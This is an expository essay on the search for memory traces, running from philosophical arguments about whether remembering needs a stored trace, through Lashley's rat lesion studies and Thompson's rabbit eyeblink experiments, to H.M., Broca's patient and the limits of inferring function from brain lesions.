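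Remembering requires a particular kind of causal connection between an experience and its later recall. Suppose a man describes an accident to a friend, loses his memory of it through a later injury, and then hears about it from the friend. If he now describes the accident, his experience is a cause of what he says, but he is only repeating what he heard. Martin and Deutscher concluded that the experience must produce a state in the person, and that this state or a series of successors must last until recall and then help produce the recollection. They also required the state to be a structural analogue of the experience, as the groove in a gramophone record is of the music. Without this requirement, a person would count as remembering even if the experience had only left him suggestible, so that he accepted whatever anyone told him about it.

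Martin and Deutscher don't think remembering requires conscious belief. In one of their examples, a painter paints a farmyard that he thinks is imaginary, but his parents recognise it as one he saw as a child. Martin and Deutscher say he is remembering it without realising. This judgement is plausible only if something from the original scene survived in him, which is what they want to show.

In *Memory and Mind* (1977), Norman Malcolm denied that memory requires a trace. He argued that when people say someone knows where the keys are because she saw them there, they are not theorising about what happened inside her in the meantime. To keep a memory, in his view, is to keep an ability, which a person can do without storing an object. Ludwig Wittgenstein had gone further in *Zettel* (1967). He asked why recognising a man after many years should need a cause in the nervous system, and why there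 should not be a psychological regularity with no physiological regularity underneath it.

Malcolm is probably right about the concept. People talked about remembering long before they knew the brain was involved, and they could have denied that it stored anything without contradicting themselves. But a claim can be true without following from the meaning of a word, as Place and Smart said about lightning. If the shock left no physical difference, a mouse that had received it would behave differently in the same box from a physically identical mouse that had not. The shock would have to act directly on the later behavior, with no physical trace in between. Bertrand Russell took this possibility seriously in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), where he borrowed Semon's vocabulary and called it mnemic causation. No other science has needed such a cause, which is a strong reason to expect a trace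 but does not prove that there is one. The argument also does not support the demand for a structural analogue, since a trace might make recall possible without resembling the experience.

In *Dismantling the Memory Machine* (1978), Howard Bursen argued that memory traces would be useless even if they existed. Suppose a woman sees a familiar face and her brain holds thousands of traces. Some mechanism has to pick out the trace of that face. To do so, it must recognise that the face and the trace belong together, and recognition is a form of memory. The theory therefore explains her memory by assuming a mechanism with its own memory, which needs explaining in the same way.

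The regress stops if a cue can activate the right trace without anything having to choose it. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that works this way. For example, a network of four units, each either +1 or −1, can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) in the connections between its units. The connection between two units is +1 if their values in the pattern match and −1 if they differ. Suppose the network then receives a damaged cue, (+1, +1, −1, +1), in which the last unit is wrong. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the connection between them, adds the results, and takes the sign of the total. The last unit receives −1 from each of the other three, for a total of −3, so it switches to −1. The other units keep their values, so the network restores the pattern without searching a store or comparing the cue with anything.

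The example shows that retrieval need not involve a regress, though a real brain may work quite differently. It also shows how a distributed trace could work, which neither Bursen nor Martin and Deutscher considered. A larger network can store several patterns by adding together the connection strengths for each pattern, so that each connection contributes to all of them. Cutting a few connections would tend to weaken many memories slightly without removing any one of them. In *Philosophy and Memory Traces* (1998), John Sutton defended distributed traces against the philosophical objections.

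## Lashley's lesion experiments and the search for the memory trace in animals

Karl Lashley's experiments, rather than a philosophical argument, led him to believe in distributed memory traces. For 33 years, up to his 1950 paper *In Search of the Engram*, he tried to find where animals keep what they have learned, mostly by removing parts of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He began with a definite theory of what he would find.

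Lashley tested the theory that a habit depends on a longer version of the path behind the knee-jerk reflex, in which a tap below the kneecap sends impulses along sensory fibres to the spinal cord and back along motor fibres to the leg muscle. On this theory, training connects a sense organ to particular muscles through particular cells in the cortex, and the habit uses those same connections every time. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, likened this to a telephone system in which only certain wires can connect two instruments. If the theory is right, only cutting that path should abolish the habit.

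Lashley learned the surgery from Shepherd Ivory Franz, who had trained cats to escape from a puzzle box. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts that the cats lost the habit when Franz removed their frontal cortex but not when he removed other parts. Some of the cats that lost it quickly relearned it. If the frontal cortex had held the habit, another part of the brain could evidently hold it too.

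### Removing measured amounts of cortex

For his book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Lashley trained hungry rats five times a day in a maze with eight blind alleys, until each rat ran it ten times in a row without a mistake. He retrained them to the same standard after a ten-day break, which showed how much they forgot without an injury. He then operated immediately, waited another ten days and retrained them again, stopping after 150 runs if a rat had not recovered the habit. He later sliced each brain, drew the damage in each slice and calculated the percentage of the cortex that was missing. He operated on other rats before training them, which tested their ability to learn rather than their memory.

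Lashley also used a simpler task, in which rats had to choose a lit compartment over a dark one until they had made thirty correct choices in a row. He trained and operated on more than 150 rats for *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1926). He checked that they were following the light and not the warmth of the lamp by swapping the lights as a rat entered the lit alley. The hot bulb went dark and a cold one came on, so a rat that turned back was following the light.

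The most direct test of the path theory was to cut between areas of cortex while removing little tissue. Lashley rarely saw any effect from such cuts. The most capable rat he had studied had a cut running the length of each hemisphere, through the cortex and the fibres beneath it. With Josephine Ball, he also cut the long tracts that carry commands down the spinal cord, and the rats still found their way through the maze whichever tract was cut. Animals that had learned a task with one limb paralysed could later perform it with that limb, although the limb's motor path had taken no part in the training.

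Removing tissue had more effect. In a 1933 paper from the same series, *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley collected the earlier correlations between lesion size and how badly the rats did. A correlation of 0 would mean that rats with larger lesions did no worse than the others, and 1 would mean a perfect relationship.

| Task | Learning after the lesion | Retaining a habit learned before it |
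|---|---|---|
| Maze with eight blind alleys, lesions anywhere in the cortex | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Maze with one blind alley, lesions anywhere in the cortex | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telling light from dark, lesions in the visual cortex | 0.08 | 0.72 |

In one series of experiments on telling light from dark, rats that had lost between 13 and 40 per cent of their cortex learned the task in an average of 148 trials, hardly more than the 140 that intact rats took. But rats that had learned it before the operation forgot it afterwards, and the more visual cortex they had lost, the more retraining they needed. Apparently, intact rats use their visual cortex for this habit, but rats with a damaged cortex can learn it using some other part of the brain.

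Lashley and Wiley wanted enough animals to establish the shape of the relationship. They trained 127 rats with cortical lesions and 60 intact ones, first in mazes with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys and then, with two exceptions, in a common maze with 8. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded the errors, and they measured the lesions without looking at the training records. In the common maze, intact rats made an average of 33 errors after their first run. Rats that had lost less than 10 per cent of the cortex made 53, and the averages for losses in the tens, twenties and thirties were 143, 293 and 449. Lashley and Wiley fitted the results with the equation

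E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698L)

where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex lost. The equation gives 77 errors for a loss of 10 per cent, 155 for 20 per cent and 312 for 30 per cent, so the errors double with each further tenth of the cortex. They attached no importance to the exact form of the curve, but they found no critical size below which a lesion was harmless.

With so many rats, Lashley and Wiley could also correct an earlier finding. In the 1929 experiments, harder mazes had seemed to trouble damaged rats disproportionately. The maze with eight blind alleys was 6.5 times as difficult as the maze with one for intact rats, but 20.6 times as difficult for damaged rats. When Lashley and Wiley made mazes harder only by adding more of the same alleys, this difference disappeared. Intact rats made 5.5 times as many errors in the longest maze as in the shortest, and damaged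 rats made 5.6 times as many.

### What Lashley concluded

Lashley drew two principles from these results. Mass action holds that performance of a complex task declines with the amount of tissue lost. Equipotentiality holds that any intact part of a functional area can perform the functions of the rest, perhaps less efficiently.

Lashley and Wiley noted that some abilities depend on a particular area of the brain in an all-or-nothing way, and they listed pattern vision among the abilities that did not decline with the size of the lesion. W. W. Norton's textbook defines equipotentiality as a capacity of any part of a functional brain, which wrongly suggests that Lashley thought the whole brain was interchangeable. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarises his final position as the claims that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex and are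 not isolated connections between inputs and outputs.

Both claims are consistent with the existence of a memory trace. Lashley was joking about how hard it was to think of a mechanism that fitted his results when he wrote that the evidence sometimes made him feel that "learning is just not possible". The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* also quotes his next remark, that learning nevertheless does sometimes occur.

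Lashley was less careful about what the memory trace might be. In 1930, he allowed that the cells responsible for a habit might be "widely and uniformly scattered", or that there might be no special cells at all, but in the same paragraph he decided that memory must be a property of the total mass of tissue rather than of individual cells. His lesion experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities.

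### Whether every part of the cortex counts equally

The evidence for equipotentiality in mazes was weaker than the evidence for mass action. Lashley and Wiley selected 51 rats whose lesions lay almost entirely in one area and averaged about 16 per cent of the cortex. Rats with damage to the areas for movement, touch and vision made 154, 173 and 157 errors in the common maze, and these similar scores support equipotentiality. Rats with damage to the auditory area made only 92. There were too few rats for a firm conclusion, and Lashley and Wiley called their data inconclusive on whether all areas were exactly equivalent.

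Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed Lashley's 1929 data on retention. Lashley had reported that no rat missing less than 10 per cent of its cortex lost the maze habit to a significant degree, and that serious loss was rare below 15 per cent. Thomas divided the rats by the location of the damage as well as its size. Five rats that had lost between 9.7 and 11 per cent of the cortex, all of it from the parietal and occipital areas towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after the operation than before. Among rats with slightly larger lesions, the five with damage in this region also got worse, while the four with little or no damage there showed no significant change. Some rats made few errors despite losing as much as 31 per cent of the cortex, and most of them had kept the parietal region.

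Four rats are too few to show that damage outside the region is harmless. The size of the lesion also mattered within the region, since rats that had lost less than 5 per cent of the cortex from the same region remembered the maze. But Lashley had dismissed the spared region because other rats lost the habit with that tissue intact. Thomas rightly answered that this doesn't make the regions equal, since one may matter more than another even if damage to either can abolish a habit.

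An alternative explanation is that a rat can solve a maze by smell, by sound, by the look of the alleys or by the feel of its own turns. If it learns all of these cues at once, each could have its own local trace, and removing one trace would leave the others. A larger lesion would remove more traces and do more harm, so local traces could together produce mass action. As Pickett (1952) recounts, the psychologist Walter Hunter objected that Lashley had never shown the maze habit to be independent of the senses, and he cited experiments in which rotating the maze disrupted sound cues.

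The theory of separate sensory traces explains some of the results but not all of them, and Lashley had some good replies to it. Lashley and Ball (1929) trained rats in the maze, cut the spinal tracts that carry sensation from the body and tested them again. Lashley later reported that the maze habits of such rats were undisturbed, even when he also removed outside cues after the rats had their bearings. Lashley and Wiley added that depriving a rat of a sense harmed its maze learning much less than damaging the cortex for that sense. In 1943 Lashley reported that rats that were already blind lost a maze habit when he removed their visual cortex, so this cortex must contribute something other than sight to running the maze.

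### What the errors measured

A rat may enter a blind alley because it has forgotten the way, but also because it is distracted, slow to give up an old mistake or poor at keeping its bearings. Lashley and Wiley knew this, and their data give a strong reason to suspect a general impairment. Among intact rats, performance in one maze hardly predicted performance in another, but damaged rats that did badly in one maze also tended to do badly in the other, with correlations between errors ranging from 0.84 to 0.92. One would expect this if the lesion had damaged an ability that both mazes require, though Lashley and Wiley admitted that they could not tell what this ability was.

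These rats learned both mazes after surgery, so the lesions could not have erased their memory of either. The large experiment of 1933 is therefore good evidence that learning a maze depends on the amount of cortex, but weak evidence about where an existing memory is stored. The retention experiments test that more directly. Even in those, lesion size correlated less strongly with forgetting an old maze (0.51) than with difficulty in learning a new one (0.86), so some of the apparent forgetting was probably a general difficulty with mazes. This objection does not apply to the light-dark task, because damaged rats learned it at a normal rate. That task is Lashley's best evidence that losing more tissue can mean losing more of a memory.

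The averages also hide large differences between animals. Two rats in the shortest maze had each lost about a quarter of their cortex, but one made 38 errors after its first run and the other made 367. For almost every damaged rat that did well, Lashley and Wiley could find another with a practically identical lesion that did badly. Neither the location nor the depth of the damage explained the difference.

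### A definite trace that lesions would miss

Even if Lashley had measured memory perfectly, his results would still be compatible with a trace made of particular cells. Suppose a habit depends on 1,000 cells scattered evenly over the cortex, and any 300 of them are enough to produce it. A lesion that removes 60 per cent of the cortex, wherever it falls, destroys about 600 of these cells. The remaining 400 are enough for the rat to run the maze perfectly. An experimenter could remove each part of the cortex in turn and find none that mattered. Yet the trace is a definite set of cells, and destroying 701 of them would abolish the habit while leaving nearly all of the cortex intact.

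In this example, performance would fail suddenly once fewer than 300 cells remained, whereas Lashley found that it declined gradually. But he was averaging over many rats. If some rats need 300 of their cells and others need 500 or 800, they will fail at different lesion sizes, and the average will decline smoothly even though each rat fails suddenly. These differences would also explain why rats with the same lesion could perform so differently. In a maze with eight blind alleys, a single rat's performance could also decline gradually, because the rat could forget one turn and remember the rest.

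A lesion defined by its position is a poor tool for finding the cells that belong to a memory trace, because it also destroys all of their neighbours. None of this shows that such cells exist. Testing that requires selecting cells by their activity during learning, which became possible only with the much later work on engram cells in mice.

Hebb, who had been Lashley's student, proposed a trace of this kind in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). On his theory, a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire. Neurons that the same stimulus often activates together would therefore become a "cell assembly", a group whose members excite one another around closed loops. Once enough members were firing, the loops could keep the activity going briefly after the stimulus had gone. Hebb thought a train of thought proceeds by one assembly setting off the next.

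The cell assembly theory keeps the path theory's most useful idea, that learning changes particular connections, but drops the assumption that these connections form a single line from sense organ to muscle. The cells in an assembly can lie far apart, and because the loops between them offer alternative routes, small lesions should have little effect and large ones more, much as in Hopfield's network. The theory could also help explain why rats trained to recognise a solid white figure on black still recognised it in outline or with the colours reversed, a finding that Lashley thought ruled out fixed paths. On Hebb's theory, part of the usual input may be enough to activate the whole assembly.

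Hebb had no direct evidence that connections strengthened. Lashley had complained in 1930 that psychologists explained learning by changes at synapses that nobody had observed, and his complaint was still reasonable in 1949. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found that brief bursts of electrical stimulation could strengthen synapses in a rabbit's hippocampus for hours. *The Emergent Engram* treats this discovery, called long-term potentiation, as support for Hebb's rule. The discovery made his mechanism plausible but did not show that any particular memory was a cell assembly.

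### Searching below the cortex

Lashley looked mostly in the cortex, but large cortical lesions often damaged deeper structures by accident. He and Wiley checked whether this damage accounted for their results. When they left out the rats with significant deeper damage, the average correlation between lesion size and errors fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the accidental damage did not explain mass action. But a memory could still have depended on a deeper structure that the lesions had not damaged.

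Robert Thompson, who knew Lashley from the Yerkes primate laboratory, thought Lashley had been searching in the wrong place. According to *The Emergent Engram*, Thompson made lesions in structures below the cortex, before or after training, and reported the results in more than 120 papers and two books. For the second book, *Brain Mechanisms in Problem Solving and Intelligence* (1990), he, Francis Crinella and Jen Yu surveyed how lesions across the rat brain affected performance on several kinds of problem. Some lesions impaired the rats only on certain problems. Damage to a smaller group of structures, including the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra, impaired them on every kind, and Thompson regarded these structures as parts of a general learning system.

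His surveys found more localisation than Lashley had, but it was limited. A structure that a rat needs for every problem is unlikely to store the solution to one of them. It may keep the animal alert, help it start moving or motivate it to work for food. Lesions with more selective effects are better evidence of where a memory is stored, although even they may interrupt a route the memory uses and leave the memory itself intact.

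### A learned blink

Richard F. Thompson had more success by studying a much simpler habit. An experimenter plays a tone to a rabbit and, a fraction of a second later, blows a puff of air at one eye. At first the rabbit blinks only at the puff. After enough repetitions, it starts blinking at the tone, closing its eye just before the puff arrives.

Thompson's group first recorded from the hippocampus. Thompson, Theodore Berger and Bradley Alger reported in 1976 that neurons there began early in training to fire in a pattern that matched the course of the blink. But rabbits without a hippocampus can also learn to blink at the tone if it lasts until the puff, so the hippocampal activity reflected this learning but wasn't necessary for it. In the 1970s, David Oakley and Steele Russell showed that rabbits can learn the blink even with nearly all of their cortex removed. If Lashley had used this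 task, he would not have found the trace by removing cortex.

The essential structure turned out to be the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain and helps to control movement. David McCormick and Thompson reported in 1984 that a lesion of the dentate and interpositus nuclei, two clusters of cells deep inside it, abolished the learned blink in the eye on the same side. Further work pointed to the interpositus nucleus in particular. These experiments had better controls than Lashley's maze studies. The rabbit still blinked at the puff, so it could feel the air and move its eyelid. It could also still learn to blink with the other eye, so it could hear the tone and had not become generally slow to learn.

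A lesion that abolishes a learned response may still have missed the trace. The interpositus nucleus might only relay signals from a memory stored elsewhere to the muscles of the eyelid. In *Localization of a Memory Trace in the Mammalian Brain* (1993), David Krupa, Judith Thompson and Richard Thompson tested this with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing for a few hours. Some rabbits were trained while the drug was acting on the interpositus nucleus and the cerebellar cortex above it. They did not blink at the tone, and when training continued without the drug, they learned from the beginning, as if they had never heard it. Other rabbits were trained while the drug was acting on the red nucleus, which receives signals from the interpositus and passes them on towards the muscles. They did not blink at the tone during training either, but once the drug wore off, they blinked as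 well as fully trained rabbits.

The comparison separates learning from performance, because the rabbits with an inactive red nucleus had formed the memory but could not show it, whereas those with an inactive cerebellum had not formed it. A trace that lay earlier on the route and could form without the cerebellum should have formed during the second group's training and appeared when the drug wore off. The trace is also unlikely to form in another structure that needs signals from the cerebellum to learn, because in 1995 Krupa and Thompson blocked the main pathway out of the cerebellum during training and the rabbits still learned.

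The evidence for a trace in a small part of the cerebellum is stronger than the evidence for one in the nucleus alone. The drug also reached the cerebellar cortex above the nucleus, and that cortex sends its output through the nucleus. A lesion of the nucleus would therefore abolish the learned blink even if much of the trace lay in the cortex, where later experiments found learned timing inside single cells. John Welsh and John Harvey objected in 1989 that cerebellar lesions weakened the ordinary blink when the puff was mild, so some of the loss might come from difficulty moving the eyelid. The muscimol results are fairly good evidence against this explanation, since difficulty with movement should end when the drug wears off, but these rabbits still had to learn the blink from the beginning.

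Thompson succeeded where Lashley had not largely because of the task he used. The blink has one signal, one movement and a known route between them, and the experimenter controls when each signal arrives to within a few thousandths of a second. If a structure on that route fails, the rabbit has no other way to produce the blink at the right moment. A rat in a maze makes a series of choices, and it can use several senses to make each one and different movements to carry it out. Lashley watched trained rats gallop through the maze on one run and shuffle through it on the next, and rats with an injured cerebellum might roll through it, all without leaving the correct path. Because a rat can run the maze correctly in so many ways, there are few places where a lesion can make it fail.

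Even training with the tone and the air puff leaves more than one trace. Rabbits learn both to blink and to change their heart rate when they hear the tone. In 1984 David Lavond, Thompson and their colleagues found that rabbits with lesions of the dentate and interpositus nuclei on both sides of the cerebellum could not learn the blink but still learned the change in heart rate. The rabbit therefore stores the learned blink in the cerebellum and the learned change in heart rate somewhere else.

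## What brain damage in people shows, and the limits of lesion inference

People can also lose one kind of memory and keep another. Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008, had epileptic seizures from the age of ten, and drugs did not control them. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the neurosurgeon William Scoville had noticed that two psychotic women had fewer seizures after he removed tissue from the inner side of one temporal lobe, the part of the brain beside the ear. Scoville could find no single source for H.M.'s seizures, so in 1953 he removed this tissue from both sides of H.M.'s brain. The seizures eased, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events or facts.

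### What H.M. lost and kept

Scoville originally reported removing H.M.'s amygdala and the front two-thirds of his hippocampus on each side, together with some neighbouring cortex, according to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*. He had removed less than he reported. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* says roughly the rear half of the hippocampus survived, though nobody established whether it still worked. After H.M. died, Jacopo Annese and colleagues cut his brain into 2,401 slices, and in 2014 they also reported a small area of damage in the left frontal lobe.

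H.M. could keep something in mind for about thirty seconds. He did not recognise the hospital staff or remember the way to the bathroom. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* describes how he had also lost some memories from before the operation, including the death of a favourite uncle three years earlier. But he remembered his early life, and his intelligence was unharmed. His IQ was 116 at the age of 44 and 112 in his early seventies.

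He could also still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he thought the task was new to him. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* cautions that the experimenters told him what to do each time and that he used those instructions. He kept the improvement in his drawing, but he needed someone to tell him what to draw.

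H.M. kept his childhood memories after Scoville's operation, so they could not have been in the tissue that Scoville removed. But he could not form new memories, so that tissue must have been necessary for turning experiences into lasting memories. The operation showed where part of that process happens, but not where memories are stored. They might well be spread across the cortex, as Lashley believed. *A little history goes a long way* credits Milner's work with turning opinion against Lashley, but her findings mainly concerned how memories form, while Lashley had been looking for where they are stored.

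The memories that H.M. lost from the years before his operation are harder to interpret. The hippocampus may hold part of a recent memory until the cortex can do without it, or it may store nothing and only help memories become stable in the cortex over several years. Removing the hippocampus would have the same effect in either case.

H.M.'s older memories may also have been less complete than they first seemed. In *Medial Temporal Lobe Structures Are Needed to Re-experience Remote Autobiographical Memories* (2005), Sarah Steinvorth, Brian Levine and Suzanne Corkin found that he knew facts about his youth but had trouble recounting particular events in detail. If detailed memories of events always depend on the hippocampus, his case shows only that general knowledge of one's past can survive without it.

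### Broca's patient

Neurologists had used brain damage to locate speech nearly a century earlier. In Paris, the physician Ernest Auburtin examined a man who had shot himself in the forehead and exposed his frontal lobe. When Auburtin pressed lightly on the lobe with a blade, the man stopped speaking mid-word, and he could speak again once the pressure ended. Paul Broca heard Auburtin present the case in 1861. Soon afterwards, Broca saw a dying patient, Louis Victor Leborgne, who had lost his speech 21 years before and could say little except "tan". At the autopsy, Broca found damage at the rear of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a fold on the side of the frontal lobe. The damaged region is now called Broca's area.

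Broca examined the surface of Leborgne's brain but did not cut it open. When Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned the preserved brain in 2007, they found that the damage ran deep into the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant areas. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues then compared the outline of the damage with an atlas of 22 fibre tracts they had made by scanning 129 healthy adults. Leborgne's and H.M.'s lesions both crossed tracts leading to distant areas. The method assumes that each patient's tracts ran where healthy people's usually do.

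Leborgne may therefore have lost his speech because of the damaged fibres as much as the damaged cortex. Studies of other patients support this. J. P. Mohr and colleagues reported in 1978 that people whose strokes affected only Broca's area were often mute at first but recovered much of their speech, and that lasting loss of speech came with larger lesions.

### From a lost ability to a location

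Damage to a brain area can abolish an ability in several ways, so the loss alone doesn't show that the area represents whatever the ability requires, such as words or the layout of a maze.

A lesion may cause an impairment by cutting fibres that only pass through the damaged area. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, tested this in monkeys. Earlier experimenters had removed the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, by suction, and their monkeys then had trouble changing their choices when the rewarded and unrewarded objects were swapped. Rudebeck's group injected a toxin that kills neurons but spares passing fibres, and their monkeys changed their choices normally. Removing only a narrow strip at the back of the area by suction caused the same impairment as before, presumably because it cut the fibres.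 Scoville also used suction on H.M., so that operation may have cut passing fibres too.

Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues distinguish two ways in which damage can affect distant areas. In disconnection, damage to the tract between two intact areas prevents them from working together. In diaschisis, an intact area works badly because it has lost its usual input from a damaged area. An area affected by diaschisis may recover, and the patient may regain a lost ability even though the dead tissue does not grow back. Other areas may also take over the damaged area's function. An ability that returns may therefore have depended on the damaged area before the injury, as the light-dark habit of Lashley's rats apparently did.

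Strokes follow the blood vessels, so two neighbouring pieces of tissue that share an artery will usually die together. Damage to either will then predict a loss of speech, even if only one of them matters for speech. Yee-Haur Mah and colleagues showed in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (2014) that this shared damage can systematically shift the apparent location of a function, and studying more patients doesn't remove the problem. Moore, Rorden and colleagues found in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses* that choices of method, such as which patients to include, also strongly affect how well an analysis finds the right tissue and avoids the wrong tissue. They ran 384,780 analyses on scans from 959 stroke survivors, using simulated test scores.

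### Patients with opposite losses

A patient who fails one task and passes another may have failed only because the first task was harder. For example, lasting memory might demand more of the brain than repeating a few digits, so any general weakness would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but not B and another impairs B but not A. If A were simply harder, nobody should be able to do A normally while failing B.

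H.M.'s case is one half of a well-known double dissociation. For *Memory and the Hippocampal Complex* (1966), David Drachman and Jacob Arbit read people strings of digits to repeat, and read the same string again whenever someone got it wrong. Healthy people could learn strings of up to twenty digits this way. H.M. could repeat six digits at the first attempt, which is about normal, but he never managed seven, even after hearing the same string 25 times.

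H.M. could hold digits briefly but could not learn them. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient with the opposite pattern, K.F., in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (1969). A motorcycle accident had damaged the left side of his brain, towards the back. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, but he learned a list of ten words in about as many attempts as healthy people need. This was a problem for the popular theory that information reaches long-term memory only by passing through a single short-term store, because on that theory K.F. should have learned badly too.

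These results fit the theory that short-term and long-term memory are separate stores, but they fit other theories too. K.F. did better with digits he saw than with digits he heard, so he had lost something narrower than short-term memory in general. H.M.'s results could come from a damaged learning process rather than a missing store.

David Plaut raised a more general doubt in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995). He studied an artificial neural network that he and Shallice had trained to read forty words by way of their meanings. Half the words were concrete, like "rock", and half were abstract. The network represented each meaning as a set of features, and concrete words had more of them. One set of connections led from the letters to the meanings. Another formed a loop that adjusted a rough meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned, much as Hopfield's network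 restores a damaged pattern. Damaging the connections from letters to meanings impaired the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to the loop impaired the reading of concrete words more, because the network relied more on the loop to read them.

The network had no separate modules (self-contained parts that each do one job) for concrete and abstract words, and both kinds of word used both sets of connections. But a neuropsychologist who tested the two damaged networks might conclude that it did have such modules. Plaut then repeated the damage many times, removing the same proportion of connections from the same place but choosing them at random. Some of these lesions did more harm to concrete words and others to abstract ones. A researcher who reported one network of each kind, as neuropsychologists often report single patients, could therefore present a double dissociation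 that was due to chance.

The network's two sets of connections did contribute differently to concrete and abstract words, so the double dissociation revealed a real division of labour, though not one between the two kinds of word. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995, from their own simulations, that double dissociations without modules mostly arise by chance in small networks and tend to disappear in larger ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation for H.M. and K.F., whose losses were extreme and resemble those of other patients. Their cases are good evidence that holding digits briefly and long-term learning depend on at least partly different tissue, but not that this tissue contains the memories.

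### Silencing an area and removing it

Switching a brain area off for a short time avoids the problem that recovery may hide what the area normally does, but it can disrupt a skill that animals can still perform after the area is removed. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), by Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues, compared the two methods in rats trained to press a lever twice with a set delay between the presses. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Rats performed badly when their motor cortex was silenced with muscimol, the drug used in the rabbit experiments, but rats whose motor cortex had been removed could still perform the learned sequence after time to recover.

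Otchy and colleagues found the same discrepancy in zebra finches, whose males learn a song that they repeat almost identically. Silencing an area called Nif degraded the song at once. Permanent damage to Nif also degraded the song, but it recovered within days. Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which helps control the song. Recordings showed that silencing Nif disrupted activity in HVC, and that after permanent damage this activity returned to normal as the song recovered. One likely explanation is that neurons in HVC adjusted their excitability to make up for the lost input.

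The birds thus lost their song at first because HVC was working badly, and anyone who had only silenced Nif would have overestimated its role. This effect, called diaschisis, makes temporary silencing less reliable than it seems, because an area that suddenly loses its input has no time to adjust. Permanent removal gives it that time, but also gives other areas time to learn the task. Neither method is always better, so a result is most convincing when both produce it, as they do for the rabbit's learned blink.

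### Damaging a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete account of how the brain works, so researchers can't check an inference from a lesion against one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and an Atari games console. Using an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches), they removed each one in turn and checked whether the simulated processor could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

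Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, and one game may happen to need an operation that the other two can do without. The usual reasoning would mistakenly label a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs a *Donkey Kong* transistor. If other games had been tested, the same transistor might have seemed to serve a different game or all of them.

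One objection is that brains are not like this chip. Engineers design a processor to run any program using the same circuits, so none of its transistors could be specialised for one game, whereas parts of the brain do specialise. Removing one transistor often stops the whole machine, but brains usually tolerate the loss of a neuron and can reorganise after larger injuries. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change anything in it.

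The reply weakens the comparison, but the inference still fails. If removing parts can produce the same pattern in a machine with no specialised parts, a researcher can't conclude from the pattern alone that a brain has them. The researcher needs other reasons to think the part does one job and the task tests that job. Jonas and Kording suggest their lesions would have been more informative if the processor had performed a single mathematical operation repeatedly. Thompson's choice of the rabbit's blink had a similar advantage over Lashley's maze.

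What a lesion can show also depends on the size of the damaged part. In a parable from *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers hit with a hammer, picks out those with a faulty display and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, because the card, unlike a transistor, has a single job. She still does not know how the card produces a picture. Researchers now run similar tests, called ablations, on artificial neural networks by switching off parts of them.

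### Looking for a network shared by different lesions

Lesions in quite different places can produce the same symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives the example of amnesia, which people can develop without any damage to the hippocampus. Diaschisis and disconnection suggest an explanation, since the various lesions might all disturb one network. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping to find such networks. It usually works like this:

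1. Researchers outline each patient's lesion on a brain scan and transfer the outline to a standard brain.
2. They take fMRI scans of about a thousand healthy people at rest. In each healthy brain, they average the signal inside the outline and correlate it with the signal at every other point. Points whose signals rise and fall together count as functionally connected.
3. They combine the results for all the healthy people into one map of the places normally connected to the lesion's location, and keep only connections above a chosen strength.
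4. They lay the maps for all the patients with the symptom on top of one another and keep the places connected to most of the lesions, for example 75 per cent of them.
5. They may then compare this result with maps from patients who have other symptoms, which they call specificity testing.

The map estimates what each lesion would disturb if the patient's brain had been wired like an average healthy one. It doesn't use the patients' own brain activity. Researchers also have to choose the cut-offs in the third and fourth steps. In *Reply*, Cohen and Fox (2020) agreed with critics that researchers can choose both the strength required for a connection and the number of healthy people.

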